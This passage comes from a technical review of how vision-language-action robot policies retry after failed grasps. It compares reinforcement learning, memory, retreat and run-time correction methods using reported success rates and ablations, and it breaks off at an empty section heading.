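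Two comparisons on the T-shirt task used the same data as RECAP but different training methods. One gave more weight to actions with a high advantage, and the other used a version of PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP's method of labelling the actions.

The conference version of Amin, Aniceto and colleagues' *π∗0.6* adds an experiment that removes the robot's own runs from the training data. Trained only on demonstrations and corrections, the policy did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts. This supports the argument that corrections are not enough. But the two rounds of training on this task used no corrections, so it is unclear how many the reduced dataset contained. If it contained few or none, the experiment mainly compared the robot's own runs with demonstrations. Amin and colleagues add that the relative value of corrections and the robot's own runs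 depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

The most focused experiment targeted a single mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 runs, it succeeded 97% of the time. RL seems to have prevented the mistake, leaving the robot nothing to repair. The reward may not have done this alone, however. The main text of the 2025 version says that the experiment used no corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it.

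RECAP's gains may also depend more on corrections than the T-shirt results suggest, because RECAP helped only a little when Chen and colleagues ran it without corrections.

### Training only the second attempt

Peng and colleagues come closer to measuring retries, because their system, FoRe, has a separate policy for them. They use the force on the gripper to split each successful demonstration into a part where the robot approaches and grasps an object and a part where it carries and places it, and they train one policy on each part. To make the retry policy, they copy the grasping policy and train the copy with RL.

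For each practice attempt, the software takes an arm position from shortly after the grasp in a successful demonstration but leaves the object where it was before the grasp. The result looks like a failed grasp in which the arm has begun the carrying motion without the object. In real failures, the object may also have rolled away or tipped over, and this procedure doesn't produce such cases.

Reinforcement learning requires a policy's attempts to vary. The random noise in π0.5 makes its attempts differ, but the other policy, VLA-Adapter, has no such noise, so Peng and colleagues add some to its actions during training. The system learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results, since otherwise every attempt's reward equals the group's average. If a retry succeeds 5% of the time and each group has eight attempts, about two-thirds of the groups contain only failures and do not improve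 the policy.

The main simulated test covers 22 tasks with a suction gripper, with 50 episodes per task. FoRe raised the success rate from 69.2% to 87.6% for VLA-Adapter and from 85.9% to 92.4% for π0.5. These gains reflect several changes combined, but Peng and colleagues also tested VLA-Adapter with parts of the system removed one at a time.

| System | Success | Failures avoided, compared with no retries |
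|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA-Adapter | 69.2% | – |
| Separate grasping and carrying policies, no retries | 76.2% | – |
| Retries by the ordinary grasping policy | 82.4% | 26% |
| Retries by the RL-trained policy | 87.6% | 48% |

Splitting the task accounts for 7 points of the total gain, sending the robot back to try again for 6.2, and RL for 5.2. With 1,100 episodes per row, chance is unlikely to explain either of the last two gains. The RL gain is the clearest evidence here that RL can improve the retry itself, since the first grasp comes from the same policy in the last three rows. The 6.2-point gain shows that even an untrained second attempt helps considerably, provided something else triggers it.

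When the software triggered retries based on force alone, without checking whether the robot was trying to grip, success fell from 87.6% to 80.1%. The force also drops to zero when the robot releases an object on purpose, so the software could start a retry just after the robot had put something down.

The complete system also misses failed grasps in which the gripper never touches anything. It checks for failed grasps only after switching to the carrying policy, and it switches only after the gripper has touched something while trying to grip. If the gripper closes on air beside the cup, the retry policy never activates, and the grasping policy stays in control and may or may not try again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that FoRe depends on the grasping policy making contact. As described, the switching rules also don't limit the number of retries.

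On a real arm with a vacuum gripper, FoRe raised VLA-Adapter's average success from 26.7% to 51.7% and π0.5's from 48.3% to 70.0%, with 40 trials for each of three kinds of task. In these tests, the retry policy trained on the robot itself. The full system was compared only with the original policy, so part of the gain probably comes from splitting the task, as it did in simulation.

On the standard LIBERO tasks, FoRe had a slightly higher success rate than CycleVLA, a method that detects trouble and backs up to an earlier step. FoRe reached 98.6% against CycleVLA's 97.6% with VLA-Adapter, and 98.3% against 97.9% with π0.5. The difference with π0.5 could easily be due to chance.

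### Adding corrections to an unchanged policy

*ReCoVLA* (2026) describes a system that leaves the VLA policy as it is and trains small additional networks for recovery. The robot executes

a = a_base + β × a_correction

where β is 0 during normal work and 1 after the system has detected a failure it knows. Software also keeps the sum within the robot's limits. Because the original policy doesn't change, RL can't improve the first attempt, except when the system mistakes normal progress for a failure.

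A vision-language model first sorts the failures in simulated runs into categories, such as a can dropped near the bin or a toolbox lid left open. The researchers then train a correction network for each category in simulation. The reward depends on progress, for example on whether the gripper gets closer to the can, whether it holds the can, and whether the can gets closer to the bin. Large or jerky corrections receive a small penalty.

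If all of these are rewarded at once, a robot that earns points for moving a can towards the bin might, for example, push it across the table instead of picking it up. *ReCoVLA* therefore turns on the reward for placing an object only once the robot has grasped it, and the reward for closing the lid only at the right stage.

In the tests, a one-armed mobile robot attempted three tasks: sorting vegetables, throwing away soda cans and packing a toolbox. Each method had 20 trials per task.

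| Method in simulation | Average success |
|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 36.7% |
| With corrections, all relevant rewards active at once | 48.3% |
| With corrections, rewards active in stages | 66.7% |

The gain from 36.7% to 66.7% is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.002). The corrections avoided about 47% of the failures, close to the 48% for FoRe's retries, though the tasks and failures were very different. The evidence for the staged rewards is weaker, since success was 48.3% without them and 66.7% with them (p ≈ 0.06). The corrections also raised the average success of another VLA policy, OpenVLA, from 23.3% to 45.0%.

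*ReCoVLA* reports that the system succeeded in 61.7% of real-robot trials, 18.3 points above the baselines. The correction networks were trained only in simulation. The vision-language model checked for failures by examining five images taken 15 seconds apart, so a robot could continue with an empty gripper for some time before the system reacted.

In one simulated household task, the robot couldn't open a door because it was holding a stick of wood in each hand. Repeating the original reach, however accurately, would not have worked. The trained correction changed the retry by making the robot drop one stick and then open the door.

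The method can repair only failures that someone has reproduced in simulation. After an unfamiliar failure, the original policy continues. The policy also did not have to learn when to stop, because the researchers ended a real trial after a collision, after three minutes without progress, or after twice the average time a human operator took.

### Success on the second and third attempts

None of these experiments reports a separate success rate for the second attempt, but the attempt counts in *Dr. Grasp-RL* allow a rough estimate. Its policy is a small non-VLA network that receives the exact positions and shapes of the objects instead of camera images.

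The reward depends only on how high the hand lifts the object, with a bonus for holding it up for more than two seconds. It contains no instruction to retry. Training starts with the hand already close to a good grasp, using about 9,000 starting positions for 418 objects, and gradually moves the start further back. A version that replaced these starting positions with extra rewards for good hand positions succeeded on new objects less than 10% of the time.

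After the first network was trained, a second network learned to imitate it using fewer inputs, so that the second could run on a real robot. On about 5,000 new objects in simulation, with the hand mounted on an arm, the first network succeeded in 92.1% of episodes and the second in 88.1%. The estimates below combine these figures with the attempt counts.

| Attempt | RL-trained network | Network that imitates it |
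|---|---|---|
| First | 79% | 71% |
| Second, after one failure | 37% | 32% |
| Third, after two failures | 19% | 19% |

The second and third rows are minimum estimates, because some episodes may have ended before the hand could try again, for instance if the object rolled out of reach. They still fit the earlier argument that a failure is evidence of a difficult scene, though the decline is less steep than in the example of a strategy that is useless in 30% of scenes. Retries succeeded in about 62% of the episodes in which the RL-trained network's first attempt failed, and in 59% for the network that imitated it.

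The same calculation gives about 1% for RobustDexGrasp, which also uses RL, so RL doesn't seem to produce useful retries automatically. The comparison may be unfair, though, because each method kept its own rules for ending an episode, and some may have ended it soon after a failed grasp.

In the real-robot examples, the hand often changed its wrist position, finger positions or approach before trying again. The network's record of past actions covers less than half a second, so it has almost no memory of the failure. The changes could instead occur because the object has moved and the network was trained on many ways of grasping it.

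The imitating network also learned to retry without a reward of its own. It trained with a form of DAgger in which it copied the actions of an expert, the RL-trained network, including those after a failed grasp.

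## Comparisons of policies with and without memory

Reinforcement learning can improve a memoryless policy's second attempt, but the policy has no record of the first. A policy that receives images or notes from earlier in the rollout could choose a different grasp because the first one failed. Researchers call this in-context adaptation, since only the policy's record of the rollout changes while its weights stay the same.

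### Chopsticks and a fridge door

Physical Intelligence released MEM (Multi-Scale Embodied Memory) on March 3, 2026. MEM adds two kinds of memory to π0.6, one of the company's VLA policies. The short-term memory consists of recent camera images and joint positions, and the long-term memory is a written summary of the task so far. During pretraining, the policy received six images from each camera, taken one second apart. In later training, the team extended this to as many as 18 images covering 54 seconds.

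Processing many images at once can make a policy too slow to control a robot. A vision network cuts each image into n patches, and comparing every patch in K images with every other takes about n²K² comparisons. MEM compares patches within each image and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the same patch in earlier images. This takes about Kn² + nK² comparisons. With 1,000 patches and six images, the number falls from 36 million to about 6 million. The network then passes on only the current image's patches, which already contain information from the earlier images.

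Two tests in *MEM* concern retries. In one, the robot had to pick up a flat chopstick and put it in a bin. The training corrections used table heights in the upper half of the range, and the test used the lowest height, where the policy often misjudged the grasp. In the other, the robot had to open a fridge within four grasps, with no obvious sign of which side the hinge was on.

To collect training data, operators took over after a failed attempt and demonstrated a better one, such as a grasp at a different height. For the fridge, they also recorded attempts in which the operator didn't know at first how the door opened. The team then fine-tuned a policy with memory and a memoryless π0.6 on the same corrections. Only the policy with memory received images of the failed attempt before each correction.

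The policy with memory did much better at both picking up a chopstick and opening a fridge. According to Physical Intelligence, the memoryless policy tended to repeat a failed grasp, while the policy with memory changed its grasp after the first failure and eventually picked up the chopstick. At the fridge, the memoryless policy kept trying to open the door in the same direction, while the policy with memory switched to the other.

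Policies with and without memory can learn different things from the same recordings. Suppose half of the fridges open to the left, and the operator always tries left first. In 100 recordings, the operator pulls left 100 times and right 50 times, each time starting from a closed door. A memoryless policy can learn only to pull left two-thirds of the time, whatever it has already tried, while a policy that sees the previous attempt can learn to pull right after a failed pull to the left.

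The chopstick test also requires the policy to generalise to a new table height. A memoryless policy may learn to match its grasp height to each training table's appearance, but this helps little when the test table is lower than all of them. A policy with memory can learn to reach lower after closing its fingers above the chopstick. MEM's first author, Torne (2026), similarly argues in *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation* that memoryless policies overfit heavily to their environment, while policies with memory learn to recover.

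The limit of four grasps was meant to separate deliberate switching from repeated random choices, but it does so only if the memoryless policy pulls in one direction far more often than the other. A policy that pulled left at random two-thirds of the time would pull right at least once in four grasps with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%, compared with 56% in two grasps. The company's description suggests that the memoryless policy did strongly favor one direction. The small block-pushing policies also did, using their more common direction in 97.6% of rollouts. If the memoryless fridge policy chose its less common direction in only 2.4% of grasps, it would try that direction within four grasps about 9% of the time.

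*MEM* tests each policy with ten rollouts per task, so a gap of fewer than five or six successes could be chance. The two policies also differed in their training, since the one with memory had pretrained on image sequences and video captioning. A general difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results, though, because both did about equally well on difficult tasks that need no memory, such as folding shirts and building boxes. *In-Context Learning for Robots* proposes a cleaner experiment, which would use only the policy with memory and erase its images of the failed attempt in half of the runs.

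### A summary that leaves out failures

Images from the last minute are not enough for a task such as cleaning a kitchen, which can take 15 minutes. For these tasks, MEM splits the policy into two levels. The high-level policy is

π_HL(lₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁ | oₜ, mₜ, g)

where oₜ is the current observation, mₜ is the written summary and g is the goal. It outputs the next subtask, lₜ₊₁, such as "pick up bowl", and an updated summary, mₜ₊₁. The low-level policy turns the subtask and the recent images into movements.

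To create summaries for training, the team gave a language model the list of subtasks in each recording, each marked as a success or failure. The model had to keep only what the robot would still need. For example, it could shorten a list of three bowls of different colours to "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet".

The robot did much worse at cleaning a kitchen and at fetching the ingredients and cookware for a recipe when it used a raw list of all previous subtasks instead of MEM's summaries. The distribution shift described earlier explains this, since a failing robot's list repeats a subtask that most demonstrations name only once. MEM's summary avoids the problem because it stays the same until the robot has completed the subtask.

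However, this gives a robot that has failed three times the same summary as one that hasn't tried yet. If the images also look the same, the formula above gives the same probabilities for the next subtask. The summary removes one distribution shift but introduces state aliasing in the high-level policy. This conflicts with a purpose *MEM* gives for long-term memory, keeping track of "which subtask has repeatedly failed".

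The short-term images can fill only part of this gap. If each attempt takes ten seconds, 54 seconds of images cover about five attempts, and the five seconds used in pretraining cover half of one. The low-level policy can change its grasp after a recent miss, but it can't distinguish the sixth miss from the twentieth. Another formula in the paper also gives recent images to the high-level policy, which would help it detect recent failures but not count older ones. A robot with this memory could therefore keep varying its attempts without ever stopping.

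Engineers could keep the failures in the summary. The language model that writes the training summaries already receives the failure marks, so it could add a phrase such as "two failed attempts to pick up the bowl". The policy would then need enough recordings of repeated failures to learn how to respond to such phrases. Alternatively, engineers could leave the summary unchanged and use an ordinary program outside the network to count consecutive repeats of a subtask and stop the robot after five.

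The robot also did worse when either kind of memory was removed separately. Without the recent images, it sometimes couldn't track how long it had been washing a plate or wiping a surface, and could get stuck repeating the action indefinitely. This kind of loop doesn't start with a failed attempt. Remembering the written step "wash the plate" doesn't prevent it, because that step doesn't record how much washing the robot has done.

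### Trying batteries until one combination works

*MemBodied*, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed count of what a robot does after a failed attempt. In the simulated battery task mentioned earlier, a two-armed robot tries two batteries in different orientations until a meter shows that both are the right way round. The current image doesn't show which combinations have failed.

MemBodied adds a memory of fixed size to π0. Each layer of the network that generates actions has a 128 × 128 matrix, S, which starts every rollout with the same values. After each action chunk, the policy stores a vector v that combines the robot's actions with what the cameras showed afterwards. It stores v under a key k, a vector of length 1 that represents the situation in which the robot acted. Without the learned gates that control how much to keep and overwrite, the update is

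S_new = S + (v − Sk)kᵀ

The policy reads the memory by multiplying the matrix by a vector for the current situation. If that vector is k again, the result is S_new k = Sk + (v − Sk) = v, the most recent outcome in that situation. When the battery holder looks the same as before, the robot can therefore retrieve the result of its last test. An older result stored under the same key would be lost, although the real memory is more complicated because it has gates and uses different keys in different layers. A separate part of the memory keeps a compressed copy of the first image.

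The researchers ran 50 pairs of rollouts, using the same random seeds for the policy with memory and the memoryless one. The policy with memory seated both batteries in 23 rollouts and the memoryless policy in 20, so they were about equally good at this step. After an unsuccessful test, the memoryless policy made a median of four further attempts, and it completed the task in 8 of those 20 rollouts. The policy with memory usually needed no more than one further attempt and completed the task in 20 of its 23. The difference in completion is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons).

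The policy with memory succeeded in 40% of its 50 rollouts, compared with 16% for the policy without memory. This is good evidence that memory improves retries, since both policies reached the same stage about equally often and their results diverged only after that. The results also show that memory can do little about a weak grasp, as the policy with memory dropped a battery in 25 of its 30 failed rollouts.

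The result doesn't necessarily mean that the robot works through all the untested combinations. If each of the two batteries can go in two ways, there are four combinations. After one fails, a robot that avoids repeating it has a one-in-three chance of finding the right one on its next attempt, if all are equally likely. The robot does better than that, usually succeeding within one further attempt. The correct combinations may be unevenly distributed, or the policy may have learned an order from the demonstrations. A simple habit, such as turning one particular battery after a failure, could be enough to explain the result.

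Results for long searches were less favourable in a harder task, in which the robot arranges three coloured blocks in one of six possible orders and presses a button to test the order. The policy with memory tested 35 of the 38 arrangements it completed, while the memoryless policy tested 14 of 40. In four of the paired rollouts, the memoryless policy built an arrangement that the policy with memory showed to be correct, then took it apart without testing it. But after an arrangement failed the test, the policy with memory built and tested a new order in only 10 of 28 rollouts. In the others, it failed to rearrange the blocks or tested the same order again, and *MemBodied* found no difference between the two policies in these errors.

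Remembering that a test still has to happen is easier than remembering every order that has failed. One reason may be that the update rule can let similar situations overwrite one another in the matrix. Moving the blocks is also difficult, so the 18 unsuccessful searches are not all memory failures. There is no equivalent result from a physical robot. MemBodied raised average success from 3% to 27% on three tasks with a real robot, but those tasks required it to remember an initial layout or its progress, not the result of a failed attempt.

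### When history makes a policy worse

Giving a policy more information about the past doesn't always help. *MemBodied* also tests frame stacking, a simpler method that adds past images directly to the policy's input. The table shows results for several versions of π0, each with 50 rollouts per task.

| Memory | Battery task | Block-order task | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 6.4% |
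| Four stacked frames | 4% | 26% | 14.8% |
| Simpler matrix memory | 22% | 8% | 16.8% |
| MemBodied without the first image | 30% | 32% | 37.6% |
| Full MemBodied | 40% | 22% | 50.0% |

On the battery task, the policy with stacked frames succeeded in two rollouts, and the memoryless policy succeeded in eight. This difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09), but the stacked frames didn't provide the large gain that MemBodied did. The frames were 50 simulation steps apart, so four of them covered about 150 steps of a task that typically lasts around 700. The failed test may often have left this window before the robot had to choose the next combination. In those cases, the policy had to process extra images that didn't show the failed test.

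In another version, the simulator added a correct list of the tested battery combinations to the memoryless policy's instructions. The policy had never trained with such lists, and it succeeded in none of 50 rollouts, compared with eight successes without the list (p ≈ 0.006). MEM's raw list of subtasks had a similar problem. Both results suggest that a policy must train with records of failures before they can improve its retries.

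A policy with memory can also learn a shortcut that works in training but fails on the robot. Suppose a ten-second recording of a robot grasping a cup contains 500 commands, and the gripper command changes only twice. A policy that always repeats the previous gripper command is right 99.6% of the time without using any information about the cup. But when it controls the robot, it never closes the gripper. Researchers call this the copycat problem.

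The copycat problem is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but is not the reason for it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described causal confusion in imitation learning in 2019, and Wen and colleagues studied copycat policies in 2020. A copycat policy relies on the previous action, which usually resembles the next one because demonstrations are smooth. For example, it may decide whether to close the gripper based on its previous action rather than on whether the cup is between its fingers.

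Memory can help a policy stop repeating a failed attempt, but it can also reinforce the repetition if the policy copies its recent actions. Copying is especially harmful just after a missed grasp. The robot's recent history shows a closed gripper and a rising arm, and a copycat policy continues that movement instead of reopening the gripper. If the robot has already made two identical reaches, the history could even make a third more likely.

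MEM uses no special training objective to discourage copying past actions, yet it performed as well as the memoryless π0.6 on tasks that need no memory. The team attributes this largely to varied pretraining data, which includes internet videos and robot recordings that differ in quality, speed and control frequency. If similar movements appear at different speeds, with and without mistakes, the last action becomes a less reliable guide to the next one, so predicting the next action depends more on the objects in the image.

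One comparison in *MEM* partly supports this explanation. A version that gained memory only during fine-tuning did much worse on memory tasks than one that had memory throughout pretraining, even though both were pretrained on the same varied robot data. Varied data seem to help most when the policy learns to use its memory while training on them. But the experiment didn't test the same amount of less varied data, and it measured task success, not copying. Other differences could explain why MEM avoided the problem.

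The correction data may also have discouraged the policy from copying its earlier movements. In the chopstick recordings, the history shows a grasp at one height and the action to imitate is a grasp at another, so copying would produce the wrong action.

What the policy stores matters as much as how far back its memory goes. *ActiveArena* tests this on 35 simulated tasks in which the robot has to turn its head and body to find objects. With the same network design, average success in familiar scenes was 27% with no memory and 63% when the policy stored an image after every action chunk, up to 12 images. In scenes with new backgrounds and more clutter, success rose from 6% to 48%.

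Storing an image only when the predicted subtask changed worked much less well. With the same limit of 12 images, average success was 28% in familiar scenes. On tasks where the robot had to handle an object to discover something about it, success was 1.2%, compared with 6.0% without memory. *ActiveArena* attributes this to wrong subtask predictions, which cause the policy to store images too early or too late. This rule might also store no image of a failed attempt, because a robot that misses an object and tries again may stay in the same subtask.

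A rule that stores an image whenever the gripper opens or closes should record a missed grasp. The experiments tested a similar rule that also responded to movements of the arms, head and torso. It stored too many irrelevant images when the robot's movements were jittery, and increasing its capacity usually made the results worse.

The benchmark also includes side-by-side examples of π0.5 alone and with MemER, a system in which a vision-language model chooses images to remember and gives subtasks to π0.5. In one task, the robot turns over a grey block to see the colour on its back, then places it on the matching pad. On its own, π0.5 kept going back to inspect the block and never placed it, while MemER remembered the colour and moved on. π0.5 was repeating a step that had already succeeded, as it did in the earlier example when it kept handling a block after placing it, and much like the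 BEHAVIOR robot that replanned constantly and began opening a door again while passing through it. Because MemER also plans subtasks, the examples don't show how much of its advantage comes from memory alone.

### Whether the remembered content guides the action

A policy may respond to its memory without using it to make the right choice. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) tests for this with pairs of simulated histories that lead to the same present. In one task, the robot picks up a block from one of several trays and later has to return it. When it must choose a tray, the candidate trays are empty and the images, joint positions and instruction are the same for both histories, so the policy can identify the correct tray only from memory.

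The researchers ran the policy once with each of the two memories, using the same random noise both times, so any difference between the actions must come from the memory. They also checked whether each action moved the block towards the tray that its history required, and repeated the test with several random seeds.

Mem-0, a policy with a memory of past images, succeeded in all 20 ordinary runs of this task. In a test on 64 pairs of histories, switching the memory changed the action in every pair. But the policy moved towards the correct tray in only 73% of cases, and it was right for both histories under all three seeds in only 20 pairs. Most errors came at one position, where it was right 11.5% of the time, compared with 87–98% at the other three.

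In a second task, the robot swaps two identical blocks between trays, using an empty tray as an intermediate stop. Mem-0 had succeeded in 19 of 20 ordinary runs. At one of the later moves, the action again changed with the memory in all 24 pairs, but the robot headed for the same tray with either memory, so in every pair it was right for one history and wrong for the other. The average size of the change was about the same as in the first task, so measuring how much an action changes would not have revealed this difference between the tasks.

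The memory was still useful, because its content determined where the block went. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues interrupted ordinary runs of the first task and replaced the stored history with one from a run with a different correct tray. Mem-0 and a second policy, BridgeVLA++, each then took the block to the tray that was correct in the substituted history in all 48 continuations. When the researchers restored the robot's own history instead, the policies succeeded in 47 and 48 of 48 continuations.

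The two kinds of result differ partly because a robot can settle on a target gradually. When the researchers replaced Mem-0's history early in the task, the next few movements didn't favour either tray, but every robot later went to the tray in its memory. A test of only the start of a movement can therefore miss an effect of memory. For the same reason, the start of a second reach may look like a repeat of the first even if the robot later changes its grasp.

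Tests on a real two-armed robot were less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues retrained Mem-0 for the robot and ran 32 trials on each of two tasks. The robot chose the correct target in 6 trials on one task and 8 on the other, and it chose no target in more than half of all trials. Changing the random seed altered the planned joint angles by an average of 0.067 radians, about nine times as much as changing the memory did. If a robot with this kind of policy makes a different second attempt, the difference could easily come from the random seed.

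None of these decisions followed a failed attempt, but the same method could test retries directly. At the fridge, one history would contain a failed pull to the left and the other a failed pull to the right, and the arm and door would then be returned to identical positions. If the policy uses its memory of the failure, swapping the histories should reverse the direction of its next pull. To rule out a chance preference for one direction, the reversal would have to occur whichever history was swapped in, and with different random seeds.

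## Experiments that alter the next attempt at run time

Even a policy without memory can make a different second attempt if other software changes something after the first one fails. The software can adjust the network's weights, move the arm back, or choose among several actions the policy proposes. Extra attempts alone raise the success rate, so a fair test compares the altered retry with plain re-execution of the unchanged policy, not just with a single attempt.

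### Learning from one failed attempt

FAR (Failure-Aware Retry), which Hao and colleagues released in July 2026, retrains the policy slightly between attempts. They tested it on small policies, each trained from scratch on one task, and have not yet tried it on a VLA policy.

An attempt fails if the robot hasn't finished by a time limit. A value network V, trained on the same demonstrations as the policy, then estimates how close the robot was to success at each moment. For each eight-step action chunk, FAR calculates the change V(sₜ₊₈) − V(sₜ), where sₜ is the situation at step t, and marks the 10% of chunks where this change is lowest as likely causes of the failure. In one example, these were the moments when the gripper pushed a can away.

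For each marked chunk, the policy proposes 64 alternatives for the same situation. FAR discards those that are closer to the failed chunk than average, along with any that are very far from it, and keeps the eight that a second value network rates highest. Ten training steps then reduce the loss

L = −log σ(β[ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)])

where a⁻ is the failed chunk, a⁺ is an alternative, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The term ℓ is the policy's error when it reconstructs a chunk from noise. A smaller error means that the policy is more likely to output that chunk, so this training favours the alternatives over the failed movement.

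The arm returns to its starting pose, but the objects stay where the failure left them. During the retry, the software also adds small random perturbations to the actions about half the time. On a real robot it smooths them, since rapid jitter could damage the arm.

Successful retries can later become training data. The policy trains on the demonstrations and all successful runs, with more weight on high-advantage actions, while the value networks also train on the failures. Allowing several attempts per episode produced more training data per scene reset.

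### How much the extra attempts contribute

Hao and colleagues used nine simulated tasks, such as opening a door, stacking blocks and putting a can in a bin. They tested three of the tasks with two amounts of training data, for a total of 12 settings with 150 episodes each. The averages below cover all 12 settings.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | 1 | 49.6% |
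| Unchanged policy, plain retries | 5 | 62.0% |
| Bellman-Guided Retrials | 5 | 61.5% |
| FAR | 5 | 67.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.6 points comes from comparing five attempts with one. Plain retries account for 12.4 of those points and FAR's changes for the other 5.2. FAR did better than plain retries in every setting, but most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between random seeds.

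With plain retries, at least one of five attempts succeeded 62% of the time on average. The figure would have been about 94% if the attempts had been independent, each with the same chance of success as the first one in its setting. When the first attempt failed, a later one succeeded in only about a quarter of episodes with the unchanged policy and about 35% with FAR.

The perturbations produced much of FAR's advantage. In six of the settings, plain retries averaged 68.3% success, retries with perturbations alone 72.0%, retries with retraining alone 72.8%, and the full method 74.9%. Random noise contains no information about the failure, yet adding it helped almost as much as retraining. Penalising the failed chunks without offering alternatives reduced success to 61.3%, below plain retries, which fits Park and colleagues' warning about such penalties.

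The real-arm tasks were closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and pouring tea. Each method had 20 episodes per task and up to three attempts per episode. FAR's average success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher than that of a single attempt, or seven more successes in 60 episodes. This gain again combines the effects of the extra attempts and the changes to the policy.

Bellman-Guided Retrials, the third method in the table, comes from *To Err is Robotic* (2024). It also uses a value function to detect poor progress, but it does not change the weights. Instead, it steers the policy away from states where it did badly before. *To Err is Robotic* reported gains of more than 20% in simulation and 50% on a real robot. Hao and colleagues built their own version for comparison, and it did no better than plain retries. They suggest that a failed attempt often moves the object, so avoiding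 the old action no longer helps.

### Backing up to an earlier subtask

*CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged between attempts but requires some training beforehand. The VLA policy learns to output two extra numbers with each action, one for its progress through the current subtask, from 0 to 1, and one to signal that the subtask is over.

When the predicted progress reaches 0.9, a vision-language model uses one image from a fixed camera and one from the wrist camera to determine whether the robot should continue or return to the earliest subtask that would restore what is missing. If a bowl has slipped out of the gripper, for example, the robot should return to the grasp. To return, the arm replays its recorded movements in reverse. The system allows up to three retries per subtask.

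Before the retry, the policy samples N = 8 action chunks, and the software picks the one that is closest to the others on average:

a* = argminᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ d(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Here d is the distance between the paths that the gripper would follow. In practice, the software first finds the densest cluster of samples, then chooses one from it. Ma and colleagues reason that a policy trained on successful demonstrations produces good movements more consistently than bad ones.

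FAR searches for actions that differ from the failed one, whereas CycleVLA searches for the policy's most typical action. The typical action is a good choice if the first attempt failed because of an unlucky sample, but if the policy consistently aims too far to the left, its typical action will also be too far to the left.

On the simulated LIBERO tasks, the separate parts of CycleVLA had the following effects.

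| System | Success | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.3% | – |
| Backing up, then a random sample | 92.5% | 302 s |
| Backing up, then the consensus sample | 95.3% | 215 s |
| Consensus from the first attempt on, without the failure check | 96.9% | 464 s |

Backing up and trying again added 3.2 points, and the consensus choice added another 2.8. But the consensus choice helped at least as much when the robot used it from the start (last row), which suggests that it isn't specifically a remedy for failure. In a separate analysis of eight tasks with 200 episodes each, the estimated chance of picking an action from a successful run rose from 90.2% to 95.5% with the consensus of eight samples.

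How much retries helped also depended on the policy's underlying skill. Ma and colleagues stopped training at three points and measured success with and without correction. Correction removed about 25% of failures in the least trained version (raising success from 73.2% to 80.0%), 36% in the next and 56% in the fully trained one.

On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting and camera position, CycleVLA raised the success rate of π0.5 from 65.0% to 86.0%. That comparison includes the extra training on subtasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retrying. On a real robot, CycleVLA averaged 91% on one precise task and two long ones.

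Whether a typical or a different action is better depends on why the first attempt failed. *RoboARCade* (2026) has data on this, but for general-purpose AI models that control robots, not for VLA policies. After an attempt failed through imprecision, the next one succeeded in 9–37% of cases, depending on the model and set-up. After a wrong approach, the next attempt succeeded in 2–26% of cases and used a wrong approach again in 38–76%. After the model went for the wrong object, no retry succeeded, though there were at most 14 such retries per model.

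### Comparing a rescue with a plain re-run

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often π0.5 succeeds by luck on a second run after failing the first, using four simulated tasks with 972 pairs of runs each. They ran each scene without help, with a correction system, and once more without help as a placebo. The correction system waits until the arm stalls, lets a small trained network move it for 40 steps, and then returns control to π0.5.

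On a task with a hammer and a block, 63.5% of the failed runs succeeded when re-run with the correction, but 43.2% also succeeded when re-run without it. About two-thirds of the successes with the correction would therefore have happened anyway. Overall success still rose by 13.5 percentage points. On the other three tasks, the researchers detected no gain.

The plain re-run began with every object back in its original place, which makes it easier than a real retry. This could partly explain why a single re-run rescued 43% of failures here, while up to four plain retries rescued about 25% in the FAR experiments, though the policies and tasks also differed.

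Sheng and colleagues then replaced the trained network with a script that moved the arm back to its position from 120 steps earlier. On the hammer task, this raised success by 14.9 points, or by 15.3 when a timer triggered the script instead of the stall detector. Neither gain differed detectably from the trained network's. Pausing the arm, or making it perform one fixed movement, changed success by less than two points. The gain on this task seems to come from returning the arm to an earlier position, rather than from the interruption or anything the network had learned.

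*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* measures the benefit of retreating separately from that of extra time. Doubling the time limit raised the success of three unchanged VLA policies on long simulated tasks by only 2.3–3.7 points. Under the same doubled limit, retracing the arm's path added another 7.4 points for SmolVLA, 7.1 for π0-FAST and 1.6 for π0.5, which already succeeded 94.7% of the time. Retracing the path past a grasp also reopens the gripper, so it has the same effect as the hand-written rule from the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Allowing π0.5 up to five retreats instead of one made no detectable difference.

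Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with FoRe, where sending the robot back helped slightly more than RL did.

### Changing the instruction

Another option is to tell the policy in writing what to do differently, such as lowering the gripper further before closing it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested such corrections on four simulated tasks. For publicly released VLA policies, they rescued fewer failed episodes than plain retries did. A policy may never have trained on such detailed instructions, which would make the new wording another unfamiliar input.

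*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) avoids this problem by turning a person's sentence into a small shift that the software adds to the policy's actions. The shift is meant only to bring the robot back to a point from which the policy can finish by itself. The sentence has to specify the right amount of movement at the right time. When GPT-5 mini wrote the corrections from the same videos with a simple prompt, it rescued none of the failures in up to ten attempts, though stronger models might do better.

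### Time, false alarms and displaced objects

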